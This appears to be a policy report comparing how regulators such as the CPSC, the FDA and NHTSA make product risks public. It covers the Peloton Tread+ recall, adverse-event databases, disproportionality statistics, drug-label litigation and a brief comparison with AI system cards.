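On 17 April the CPSC (2021), which had made a public health finding so that it could warn quickly, told families with children to stop using the Peloton treadmill. It knew of 39 incidents, including a child's death. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading", according to Axios' *U.S. regulator warns against Peloton treadmill after child death* (2021), and American Spa reported that the company had refused a recall that April. Peloton recalled the treadmill on 5 May, 18 days after the warning, and offered owners a full refund. By then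 the CPSC (2021) was citing more than 70 incidents.

Critics count this as a delay too. In a statement cited by Consumer Reports, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the CPSC could not tell the public about the 39 incidents for a month and had to negotiate the wording and timing with Peloton. Parents could already have read about the child's death, but they did not know about the dozens of similar incidents, which might have persuaded them that the death was more than a freak accident.

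The Tread+ is also evidence against the claim that confidentiality is enough to make companies report. Peloton had received reports of people and objects being trapped since December 2018, according to JD Supra (2023). By the time it reported to the CPSC, it had more than 150 such reports, including 13 injuries and the child's death. A CPSC statement accused the company of keeping the agency "in the dark" for years. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay $19.065 million. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) divides this into $16.025 million for late reporting, the most the law then allowed, and $3.04 million for continuing to distribute 38 treadmills after the recall.

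Peloton and Johnson Health Tech both had the protection of Section 6(b) throughout. However, penalty cases are a biased sample. They include companies that kept quiet but leave out any that came forward because they trusted the CPSC to keep their reports private. We can safely conclude only that confidentiality does not get every company to report promptly. It may matter most to firms that are unsure whether they have a problem, and those firms seldom appear in enforcement announcements.

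### The public complaints database

The CPSC's public database is the one large exception to the secrecy. Congress created it in the 2008 reform, and the CPSC invites people to report dangerous products and injuries at SaferProducts.gov. Gentine describes the database as part of a compromise that left Section 6(b) in place.

It is slightly odd that a parent's unverified complaint can appear in public with the product's name while a company's own test results, which are probably better evidence, remain confidential. The defenders' theory can explain this, because a manufacturer might need a promise of secrecy before it reports a problem, and an injured customer does not. But their warning about false alarms is harder to accept in full, because the database has published complaints for years and neither Mintz nor Gentine names a company that it ruined.

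The database is also a poor substitute for what manufacturers know. It depends on customers knowing about it and filing reports, and many will complain only to the company. The CPSC knew of 39 incidents when it issued its Peloton warning, while Peloton had received more than 150 reports by the time it filed with the agency. The two counts may cover different dates and kinds of event, but the gap suggests that manufacturers can hold many reports the agency hasn't seen.

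### Warnings that companies oppose

Until recently the CPSC seldom warned the public about a product whose maker would not agree to a recall. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counted 38 of these unilateral warnings in 2023 and 63 in 2024, more than in the previous nine years combined. That leaves fewer than 25 for 2015 through 2022. For 2025, Product Safety Letter's *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026), an opinion piece, reported 422 recalls and said there would have been 541, or 119 more, if every company named in a warning had cooperated.

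| Year | Unilateral warnings |
|---|---|
| 2015–2022, all eight years | Fewer than 25 |
| 2023 | 38 |
| 2024 | 63 |
| 2025 | About 119 |

The number of warnings appears to still be rising. Brien Lorenze, then the CPSC's executive director, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that average monthly warnings were up 159%, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations* (2026). The article does not give the baseline for that increase.

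Congress did not change Section 6(b) during these years, so something else must explain the growth, such as the agency's own choices or the mix of companies it deals with. This supports the defenders' view that the CPSC had more freedom to warn than it used, and weakens the idea that companies hold a veto. But it does not show that the section no longer matters. The CPSC (2025) presented its record number of recalls and warnings as a way to confront foreign manufacturers that break U.S. laws. Products that break a safety rule are exempt from the notice procedure, and a small overseas seller may have little reason to fight. A large American company defending a product that meets every standard, as Fisher-Price did, is harder for the agency to overcome.

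Even a unilateral warning can come late. In six of the 2024 cases, the CPSC had received reports of a total of 10 deaths and 31 injuries before it warned the public. Manufacturers, however, worry about premature warnings. Product Safety Letter (2026) reported that in August 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers asked the CPSC to adopt a procedure for determining that a hazard exists before it issues a unilateral warning.

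### The agency's capacity in 2025 and 2026

The CPSC produced these record numbers during an unusually turbulent period. President Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and from August Peter Feldman ran the agency alone under delegated powers. Two new commissioners, Karen Sessions and Lorenze, restored the quorum on 8 September 2026 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). A public health finding by all three commissioners would be much harder to challenge than one by Feldman alone.

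Two weeks later a federal appeals court upheld the removals, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). Alexander Hoehn-Saric, one of the removed commissioners, has argued that the agency needs independence to resist unwarranted influence over its enforcement. The ruling could indirectly affect warnings, because a commissioner whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to name a company with allies in the White House. The rising number of warnings gives no sign that this has happened.

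Staff and money are a more immediate limit. The CPSC had just over 500 people in April 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). For 2027, the agency again requested a reduced budget of $135 million, which assumes 459 full-time positions. In its 2026 request, the administration also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department, which would need an act of Congress. Former employees fear that the CPSC is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026).

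The CPSC may be able to issue more warnings with fewer people because some hazards take little work to establish. An inspector can often tell that a product breaks a rule by testing a sample. Assessing the Rock 'n Play took months of work by a team that included a lung specialist, a spine surgeon and biomechanics researchers, because nobody had studied the question before. Lorenze told the Senate committee that he would make hidden and complex hazards a priority. These are also the hazards for which the CPSC most needs expert staff.

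## What can the FDA's public adverse-event reports show?

The FDA publishes reports that name a drug or device before anyone has worked out whether the product caused the harm. The CPSC generally has to notify the company first under Section 6(b), but the FDA does not. The reports can reveal a problem nobody had noticed, but they cannot by themselves show that a product caused an injury or how often such injuries happen.

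### Who has to report, and how soon

A drug maker must report an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. This includes events abroad. An event is serious if, for example, it kills someone or puts them in hospital, and unexpected if the drug's label does not already list it. The company has to report even if it doubts that the drug caused the event. It can leave known side effects for its periodic reports, so the short deadline applies to the events from which doctors are most likely to learn something new.

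The eCFR rule *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives device makers 30 calendar days to report to the FDA after they learn, from any source, of information that reasonably suggests their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. For example, a company could have to report an infusion pump that stopped in the middle of a treatment, even if a nurse noticed before the patient was harmed.

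The deadline shortens to five work days if an event calls for urgent remedial action or if the FDA has asked for faster reports, according to *21 CFR Part 803*, rapath's summary of the device rule. A company generally counts as aware of an event as soon as any employee is, according to MDCPP's copy of the rule. The 30 days can therefore start when a sales representative hears about a death, even if nobody in the safety department knows yet.

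These deadlines are longer than the CPSC's 24 hours, but they apply to individual events, which the FDA wants reported often before anyone knows whether the product has a fault. A company reports to the CPSC once it has enough information to suspect that the product is dangerous.

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics have 10 work days to report device problems. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply* requires them to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless they do not know who made the device. Doctors' offices are exempt, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Individual doctors and patients can report problems with drugs and devices voluntarily.

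Most device reports come from manufacturers. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of implants that hold artery grafts in place, put the share from hospitals and clinics at about 5%. The public record on devices therefore depends heavily on the companies that make them.

### What the public can see

For years the FDA kept adverse-event reports for drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA says the database also holds reports of medication errors and of quality complaints that led to an adverse event. The system codes each event with terms from a standard medical dictionary, which makes it easier to find reports of the same reaction when they word it differently. Anyone can search the public dashboard or download the data.

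Device reports go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, its public files include the product's name and type and the number of patients affected, but no personal data. Reports can also include a written account of what happened. These accounts are useful but hard to search, because a search for "stroke" may also return a report that says the patient did not have one.

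The FDA withholds information that could identify a patient. This protects privacy, but it also prevents outside researchers from asking the patient's doctor about other illnesses, and can make it hard for them to tell whether two similar reports describe the same person.

Until 2025, the FDA published new adverse-event reports on drugs once a quarter. That year it began publishing them daily (BioSpace, *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily*). On 11 March 2026 it launched a combined database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time. The FDA said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. It also expects fewer FOIA requests, since people will no longer need to request reports that haven't yet appeared in a quarterly release.

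AEMS started with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The FDA planned to add devices by the end of May, but that may have taken longer. In August, *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database updated monthly, and in October UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* said the FDA was moving to the new system.

The change affects how people see reports but not the duty to submit them. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), which advises companies, the law firm Morgan Lewis says that AEMS can turn search results into charts and gives access to device events going back to 1986, compared with about the last decade in MAUDE. The firm warns that more people will take the data out of context. That argument serves companies' interests, but the data are easy to misread.

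### Why a count of reports can mislead

A patient who has a heart attack a week after starting a new pill might have had it anyway. The FDA tells users of its drug database that a report does not prove that the drug caused the event, and that the report may not have been medically confirmed.

Even a large increase in reports can be hard to interpret. One example involves the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the device had been on the market for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, added machine-learning software in 2021. Before then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people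 were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were.

Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. Some reports do more than that, because they describe a specific malfunction. But Integra is right that the reports cannot establish whether the AI contributed to an injury, since a surgeon can damage an artery even when the navigation system works perfectly.

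The reports also don't show whether operations became more dangerous. Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. But if surgeons also used it in nine times as many operations, the number of reports per operation stayed the same. Interest in medical AI might also have made doctors more likely to report problems they would once have ignored. The increase is a good reason to investigate, ideally by comparing similar operations with and without the new software.

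Researchers cannot calculate the rate of adverse events from MAUDE alone because it does not contain the number of people who used each product. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 review of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, therefore warns that its figures cannot be used to compare the risks of different devices. Some of the devices had also been on sale longer than others, and their manufacturers had different reporting habits.

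Researchers sometimes get the denominator from the manufacturer. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel used in radiotherapy, uses yearly U.S. sales figures obtained from the company. The EndoAnchor researchers could not find a public count of the implants, so they asked the manufacturer, which estimated that doctors had used about 7,000 systems. Outside researchers then depend on the company whose product they are examining. Sales can also be a poor measure of use, as they were in the comparison of the Rock 'n Play with cribs.

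### Looking for signals without a denominator

Researchers can partly get around the missing denominator by checking whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with other reports. This is called disproportionality analysis, and one common measure is the reporting odds ratio.

Suppose a database contains 1 million reports, of which 2,000 concern an invented allergy drug. The researchers want to know about liver injury:

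| | Liver injury | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The allergy drug | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |

For the allergy drug, the odds that a report concerns liver injury are 40 ÷ 1,960, or about 0.0204. For all other drugs, they are 4,990 ÷ 993,010, or about 0.0050. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of 4.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that liver injury was as common in reports about the allergy drug as in reports about other drugs.

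Because 40 reports is a small number, the researchers also estimate how much chance might have affected the result. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio, then add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/1,960 + 1/4,990 + 1/993,010), which is about 0.31. Converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.0 to 5.6. Researchers often treat a result as a signal if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this result would easily qualify.

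A ratio of 4.1 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely. The 40 reports amount to one for every 50,000 users if 2 million people took the drug, and one for every 500 if 20,000 did, but the reporting odds ratio is the same in both cases. The ratio could also be high for a harmless drug, since the drug might be popular with patients who already have liver disease.

The ratio can also change when nothing about the drug has changed:

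| What happens | Liver injury reports | Other reports about the drug | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 40 | 1,960 | 4.1 |
| A news story prompts doctors to report 40 old cases of liver injury | 80 | 1,960 | 8.1 |
| Patients send in 6,000 complaints about a mild rash | 40 | 7,960 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the rash complaints make the liver signal disappear, although the same 40 people still have liver injuries. A low ratio is therefore poor evidence that a drug is safe.

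More elaborate statistics do not remove this problem. In *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) events*, Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the reporting odds ratio and three related methods to 4,460 reports about Definity, a contrast agent for heart ultrasound. Using four methods can guard against the flaws of any one formula, but all four use the same reports, so they can share the same bias.

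Looking for the same signal in a second database is a better check. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, tested the signals they found for the acne drug isotretinoin against a European database. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, a 2026 editorial, recommends this kind of replication because the results of a disproportionality analysis reflect the reporting process as much as the drug. A signal that appears in both databases is more convincing than one that appears in only one country's reports, which a local lawsuit or news story might explain. However, the same news coverage can still influence doctors in different countries.

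### What happened to the signals the FDA posted

The FDA also looks for signals itself. A 2007 law directed it to screen its drug reports every two weeks and to publish a quarterly list of new safety information and potential signals of serious risks. A drug can appear on the list before the FDA has decided whether the drug poses the risk. The FDA says in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a listing means it is evaluating the signal, and that it is not telling patients to stop taking the drug. The evaluation may lead to a label change, another public warning or no action.

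The FDA's list for April to June 2022, for example, named everolimus and sirolimus, which doctors use for some cancer and transplant patients, because of a possible drug interaction. The FDA was still evaluating it in February 2023, so doctors could know about the concern months before the agency decided whether there was a problem. Section 6(b) makes it hard for the CPSC to disclose a suspicion this early when it is based on a company's own report.

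Most posted signals lead to action. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed all 603 potential signals from FAERS that the FDA reported between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, taking regulatory action on 322 (78%) and none on the other 91. The actions included changes to the drug's label for 319 signals and a safety communication or other public statement for 59. The FDA had resolved 93% of the signals that were at least three years old.

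This suggests that the FDA's screening finds signals the agency considers worth acting on. The FDA can add a warning when it merely suspects a link, so it does not follow that 78% of the drugs caused the harm. The figures also cover only signals the FDA had already selected for its list, so they are weak evidence about the many other high ratios a researcher could find in the same data.

Dhodapkar and colleagues then looked for independent evidence on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of these, and there was relevant published research on 57. At least one study supported the agency's decision in 17 of the 57 cases (about 30%). Sentinel, the FDA's programme for studying safety in insurance and medical records, had public assessments relevant to only four signals, and none of those assessments corroborated the agency's action.

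That is a low level of support, but a lack of confirmation does not refute a signal. Of the 1,712 publications the search found, 70% described single cases or groups of cases, which often have the same weakness as the reports themselves. Dhodapkar and colleagues conclude that either the FDA relied on evidence it had not made public or it needs to evaluate signals more thoroughly. If the FDA did rely on such evidence, the public cannot check many of its decisions, even with a very open database.

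### Events that nobody reports, and reports that come late

Unreported events are hard to count. One approach is to find all the adverse events in a group of patients and check how many were reported. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, an article by CEPR, a think tank critical of the industry, cites a 2012 government report on Medicare patients in October 2008. Hospitals' own incident systems had captured only an estimated 14% of these patients' adverse events.

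The figure is old and covers harm in hospitals generally, so it is only a rough guide to the FDA's data. The FDA might receive an even smaller share, because a hospital that never recorded an event is unlikely to report it. But manufacturers also hear about problems directly from doctors and patients.

Researchers also cannot correct for unreported cases by multiplying every drug's reports by the same number, because the share of cases reported may differ between drugs. Suppose two drugs each have 40 reports of liver injury. If doctors report one case in ten for the first drug and one in 50 for the second, the true numbers are 400 and 2,000. Assuming the same reporting rate for both would hide this fivefold difference.

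There is better evidence on late reports. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), the journal's press release, gives the results:

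| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The late reports included 1,004 deaths and about 198,000 injuries. Today Headline's *More than 1.2 million medical device side-effect reports not submitted*, which reprints the release, puts the number of late reports at more than 1.2 million, but that total includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have arrived on time. The study identified about 600,000 reports as late, or 16% of those with valid dates.

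Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for high-risk devices, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the problem looks easier to fix than it would from the total alone. The researchers recommended more active enforcement by the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

The study could not show why companies were late or whether the delays harmed patients. It also relied on dates the companies reported, so a manufacturer that gave a false date for when it learned of an event could appear to have met the deadline.

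Late reports also make trends harder to interpret. If a company submits a backlog at once, the number of reports can jump even though the device has not become more dangerous. Real-time publication in AEMS does not help with this, because the FDA cannot publish reports before it receives them.

### The summary reports that the public could not see

For two decades, the FDA also let some manufacturers keep large numbers of device reports out of public view. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, companies could summarise many events together instead of filing a separate report on each. The FDA had the summaries, but the public could not find them in MAUDE. A surgeon who checked the database before choosing a device could have wrongly concluded from a short list of problems that the device had a good record.

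The FDA ended the programme in 2019 because of concerns that summaries could hide signs of danger, according to UA.News. The agency then released millions of reports received between 1999 and 2019, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. The FDA could end this secrecy without a new law because its own programme had created it, whereas the CPSC needs Congress to change Section 6(b).

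Summaries are reasonable when a company has already reported a well-understood fault hundreds of times, because the FDA may learn very little from another identical report that still takes time to write and read. According to Citeline's *MDR Reporting*, the FDA had agreed to accept more summarized reports for a majority of devices as part of a deal with the industry over the fees companies pay the agency. Manufacturers still use exemptions similar to those in the old programme, but their summaries now appear in MAUDE.

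Alyssa Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, examined all the summary reports in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025. They found 6,308 reports covering 159,503 adverse events, or about 25 events per report, according to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026). Counting each report as one event would therefore miss most of the events. Summary reports more than doubled, from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024. High-risk devices were involved in 91% of the events.

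In 57% of the summaries, the manufacturer did not identify any problem with the device or its use. Some companies also failed to mark their reports as summaries (694 reports) or incorrectly gave the number of events as one (423 reports). These errors left 11,902 events out of the totals. The FDA received 55% of the summaries after the 30-day deadline.

In an editorial published with the study, Koji Todaka of Kyushu University Hospital in Japan called for timely and accurate summaries, standard ways of identifying devices, and clear links to patient registries. Registries could be especially useful because they can include every patient who received a device, with or without complications, and so could supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks.

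## How does a finding reach a drug label?

A finding about a prescription drug can reach its label in three ways. The FDA and the company can agree on a warning, the FDA can order one, or the company can strengthen a warning itself and seek approval afterwards. A label gives doctors a conclusion about the risk, in words the regulator has checked, whereas readers of an adverse-event database have to interpret raw reports.

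### What a label contains

In drug law, a "label" covers more than the sticker on a bottle. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes prescription labelling as a compilation of information that the agency approves after analysing the company's application. The main part, called the prescribing information, is for doctors and other health professionals. Some drugs also come with written material for patients.

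Federal rules rank the risks. The Supreme Court summarized the ranking in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), an opinion that FindLaw reproduces:

- **Boxed warning:** risks that may lead to death or serious injury.
- **Contraindications:** situations in which nobody should use the drug, because the risk outweighs any benefit.
- **Warnings and precautions:** other potential safety hazards.
- **Adverse reactions:** harmful events that there is some reason to think the drug causes.

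According to the eCFR, the boxed warning comes near the top of the label's opening summary, before the drug's approved uses. Doctors can get some indication of how likely and how severe a risk is from where the label ranks it. The FDA tries to keep speculative risks off the label, because a long list of them could obscure the serious dangers and discourage doctors from prescribing a useful drug.

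Labels can also have a section on drug abuse and dependence. In 2019 the FDA asked companies to use it to describe a drug's potential for abuse, the signs of withdrawal and any features that deter abuse, according to FDAnews' *FDA Calls for 'Clear, Concise' Abuse and Dependence Labeling* (2019). Some of these risks are serious enough for a boxed warning. Managed Healthcare Executive (2016) reported that on 22 March 2016 the FDA said it would require one on immediate-release opioid painkillers, covering misuse, addiction, overdose and death. Very few of these products had one before then.

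An opioid can cause addiction without any manufacturing fault, and a person who abuses it may be getting the effect they wanted. The legal definition of an "adverse drug experience" includes harm from abuse or intentional overdose, so the FDA can require warnings about these harms as well as harms to patients who follow the instructions.

### A risk found before approval

The drug company runs the trials, then sends the FDA the results and a draft label. Since 1962 the company has had to show that the drug is safe when people use it as the label directs. Before that, the FDA had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market. FDA staff review the evidence and work out the wording with the company, and the final approval covers the exact text. The company cannot sell the drug without that approval, so it has a strong reason to accept a warning it dislikes.

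However, a concern can reach the FDA at this stage without reaching the label. In 1990 and 1991, when Merck was testing the osteoporosis drug Fosamax, its scientists worried that the drug might stop tiny cracks in bone from healing. The body constantly breaks down old bone and replaces it. Fosamax slows the breakdown, which helps prevent fractures from osteoporosis. But the body also repairs small cracks through this process, so slowing it might let a crack grow into a complete break.

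Merck told the FDA about this concern when it applied for approval. In 1995, the FDA approved a label that did not mention it. The Supreme Court later suggested that this may have been because the concern was only theoretical.

After approving a new drug, the FDA posts its reviewers' assessments, which may contain more information about a risk than the label does. Until 2025, the agency did not publish its letters refusing approval, so outsiders depended largely on the company's account of what had gone wrong. It began publishing them that year, with confidential commercial information removed. Much of the underlying application stays confidential, including trade secrets and the records of individual trial participants, so outsiders usually cannot repeat the FDA's analysis.

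### A risk found after the drug is on sale

Before 2007 the FDA could ask a company to change the label of a drug already on the market but could not order it to. That year Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes for prescription drugs, but not for over-the-counter drugs. The FDA generally uses this power for serious risks. The evidence can come from adverse-event reports, trials, published research or a new analysis of old data.

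The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guidance, sets out the procedure. Suppose the FDA decides that an invented allergy drug needs a warning about liver injury, and the company disagrees. If everyone uses all the time available, the dates would be:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The FDA sends the company a letter describing the risk and proposing new wording |
| 31 March | The company must submit a revised label or a rebuttal; it submits a rebuttal |
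| 30 April | Discussions end, unless the FDA extends them |
| 15 May | The FDA orders the change |
| 20 May | Last day for the company to appeal |
| 30 May | Last day for the company to submit the label that the FDA ordered |
| 14 June | The FDA approves the label |
| 24 June | The company is expected to have the new label on its website |

That is 115 days from the first letter. An appeal would take longer, and the FDA can extend the discussions if, for example, it wants advice from an outside committee. If the company accepts the FDA's wording at the start, it can usually begin using the new label as soon as the agency receives it.

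A company that defies an order faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, capped at $1 million per proceeding. Those sums are small for the maker of a best-selling drug. But the company cannot lawfully ship the drug while it is in violation, and the government can seize the product, so losing sales is probably the greater threat.

The FDA rarely has to order a label change. Its *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists 70 entries from July 2008 to March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. About three-quarters of the entries concern drugs approved through the shorter application that makers of generic drugs use. The small number of entries suggests that most companies agree to a change before the FDA orders it, though they may get the agency to soften the wording first.

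Outsiders cannot easily tell how often that happens. The FDA publishes every order, but it treats a first letter about a single company's drug as confidential commercial information. Doctors see the new warning when the FDA approves it. They may already have seen the drug on the agency's public list of potential signals, but they do not learn that the FDA has told the company to add a warning, or that the company has objected.

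The company can move faster by itself. Under the "changes being effected" rule, it can add or strengthen a warning when newly acquired information provides evidence that the drug causes a harm. It sends the new label to the FDA and can start using it immediately, although the agency may later reject the change. To weaken a warning, the company generally has to wait for approval.

### Who answers for a missing warning

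A company might expect the FDA's approval of its drug label to protect it in court. In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm.

Phenergan's label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery. It did not specifically warn about IV push, although using a slow drip instead would have almost eliminated the risk. Levine sued Wyeth, the manufacturer, under state law, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million. The court reduced the award because she had already settled with the clinic. Wyeth argued that federal law blocked her claim because the FDA had approved the label.

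In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. The majority held that the manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times." Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier cases in which a Phenergan injection led to gangrene and an amputation. Wyeth could have analysed these cases as they accumulated and strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. To avoid liability on the ground that federal law prevented the stronger warning, Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change, and it had none.

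The Court rejected the FDA's 2006 position that state juries could not demand more than the agency's labelling rules required. The majority gave this position little weight because it reversed the FDA's long-standing view and the agency had not invited comments on it. The majority also doubted that the FDA could monitor drug safety alone, since the agency had limited resources to cover 11,000 drugs and manufacturers knew more about their own products. It reasoned that lawsuits could uncover unknown hazards and give companies a reason to disclose risks promptly.

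Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority but noted that liability can sometimes raise prices until sick people cannot get the drugs they need. He thought the FDA might lawfully set a ceiling on labeling requirements in some cases through a specific regulation. The decision covers only drugs, because Congress has expressly overridden some state requirements for medical devices.

### From a suspected fracture to a warning

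The Court left open what would count as clear evidence, and returned to the question in a case about Merck's drug Fosamax. After 1995 Merck began to receive reports of unusual thigh-bone fractures in people who had taken the drug for years. One doctor wrote that staff at his hospital had begun calling the injury the "Fosamax Fracture". Merck also found a significant incidence of such fractures in its own statistical analysis.

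The opinions that FindLaw reproduces give the later dates:

- **2008:** Merck asked the FDA for permission to mention thigh-bone fractures under adverse reactions and to add a longer discussion of "stress fractures" under precautions.
- **2009:** The FDA accepted the first change and refused the second, writing that stress fractures might not be clearly related to the unusual fractures in the medical literature. It invited Merck to resubmit, but Merck withdrew the application.
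- **September 2010:** An expert task force found no established causal link, but it reported that the risk seemed to rise with longer use.
- **October 2010:** The FDA announced that it would require a warning on Fosamax and similar drugs.
- **January 2011:** Merck and the FDA agreed on three paragraphs for the warnings and precautions section.

The warning came more than 15 years after approval, and it was not a boxed warning. More than 500 patients who suffered these fractures between 1999 and 2010 sued Merck. One was a 70-year-old woman whose leg gave way in 2009 as she turned to unlock her front door. She had taken Fosamax for about ten years, and said she would not have done so if she had known about the risk.

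Merck argued that the 2009 refusal proved the FDA would have rejected any adequate warning. In *Albrecht*, the Supreme Court held that this defence succeeds only if the company fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA then told the company that it would not approve the warning. A judge decides whether both conditions are met. This gives companies a reason to be candid with the FDA, because a company that withholds evidence cannot use this defence when patients sue.

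Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought the majority had described the facts unfairly. The FDA had studied the fractures for years and stayed in contact with Merck. Months after its refusal, it publicly stated that the data had not shown a clear connection. Since 2007 the agency has had its own duty to act when it decides new information belongs on a label. In his view, if the FDA knows about a risk and does nothing, the natural conclusion is that it considers a warning unjustified.

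That is a reasonable reading of the FDA's silence when the agency has seen all the evidence. It is less convincing for Fosamax, because the FDA objected to the term "stress fracture" again in 2010, this time explaining that doctors would take it to mean a minor injury. Merck might have won approval with clearer wording.

The case then went back to the lower courts. According to Merck (2025), the trial court found that the company had met both conditions. The appeals court disagreed. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the appeals judges found the refusal letter ambiguous, since the FDA might have doubted either the science or Merck's wording, and resolved the doubt against Merck. On 16 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. Its refusal revived 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme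 Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025), though the patients still have to prove their claims.

A stronger warning helps only if someone acts on it. The jury in Levine's case found that an adequate warning would have prevented her injury. But there was also evidence that the physician assistant had exceeded the dose on the label and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. The dissenting justices doubted that more words on the label would have made a difference. Neither her case nor the Fosamax patient's account can show how much warnings, boxed or otherwise, change prescribing in general. To measure that, researchers would need to compare prescriptions before and after a warning and account for news coverage and new rival drugs.

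### How a system card differs

An AI developer writes its own system card. It may ask outside experts to test the model, but no U.S. agency has to approve the text before release. The developer can correct the card at any time without needing anything like the "changes being effected" rule. It can also choose vague wording that an FDA reviewer might have rejected.

The consequences of leaving out a risk are less certain too. An omission might violate a disclosure law such as California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable models. But no federal agency has the power over AI models that the FDA has over drugs, to order a specific warning and stop sales if the company refuses. Someone harmed by a model, perhaps without ever using it, could sue but would have much less settled law to rely on than Levine had.

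System cards have one advantage over drug labels because they can include early and uncertain findings. Like many dangerous-capability findings, Merck's concern in 1990 rested on a plausible mechanism, and no patient had yet been hurt. The FDA left that concern off the label. If regulators applied the same standard to system cards, developers might have to remove some of their current warnings about what their models could soon help people do.

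## When must a carmaker make a defect public?

A carmaker must report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. NHTSA then publishes the report without the company's permission, and the company must notify owners and fix the fault for free. The weakness in the law is that the five days start only when the company or NHTSA decides that there is a safety defect, and neither has a deadline for deciding.

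### What counts as a safety defect

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act defines a defect broadly, to include faults in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. A defect can trigger a recall only if it relates to "motor vehicle safety", which means protecting the public from an unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens. A radio that cuts out is a defect, but it doesn't normally affect safety. The Act protects the public as a whole, so a fault that endangers only pedestrians can qualify.

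The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, but the Act does not specify how much, so companies can argue that a fault is too rare or too minor to count.

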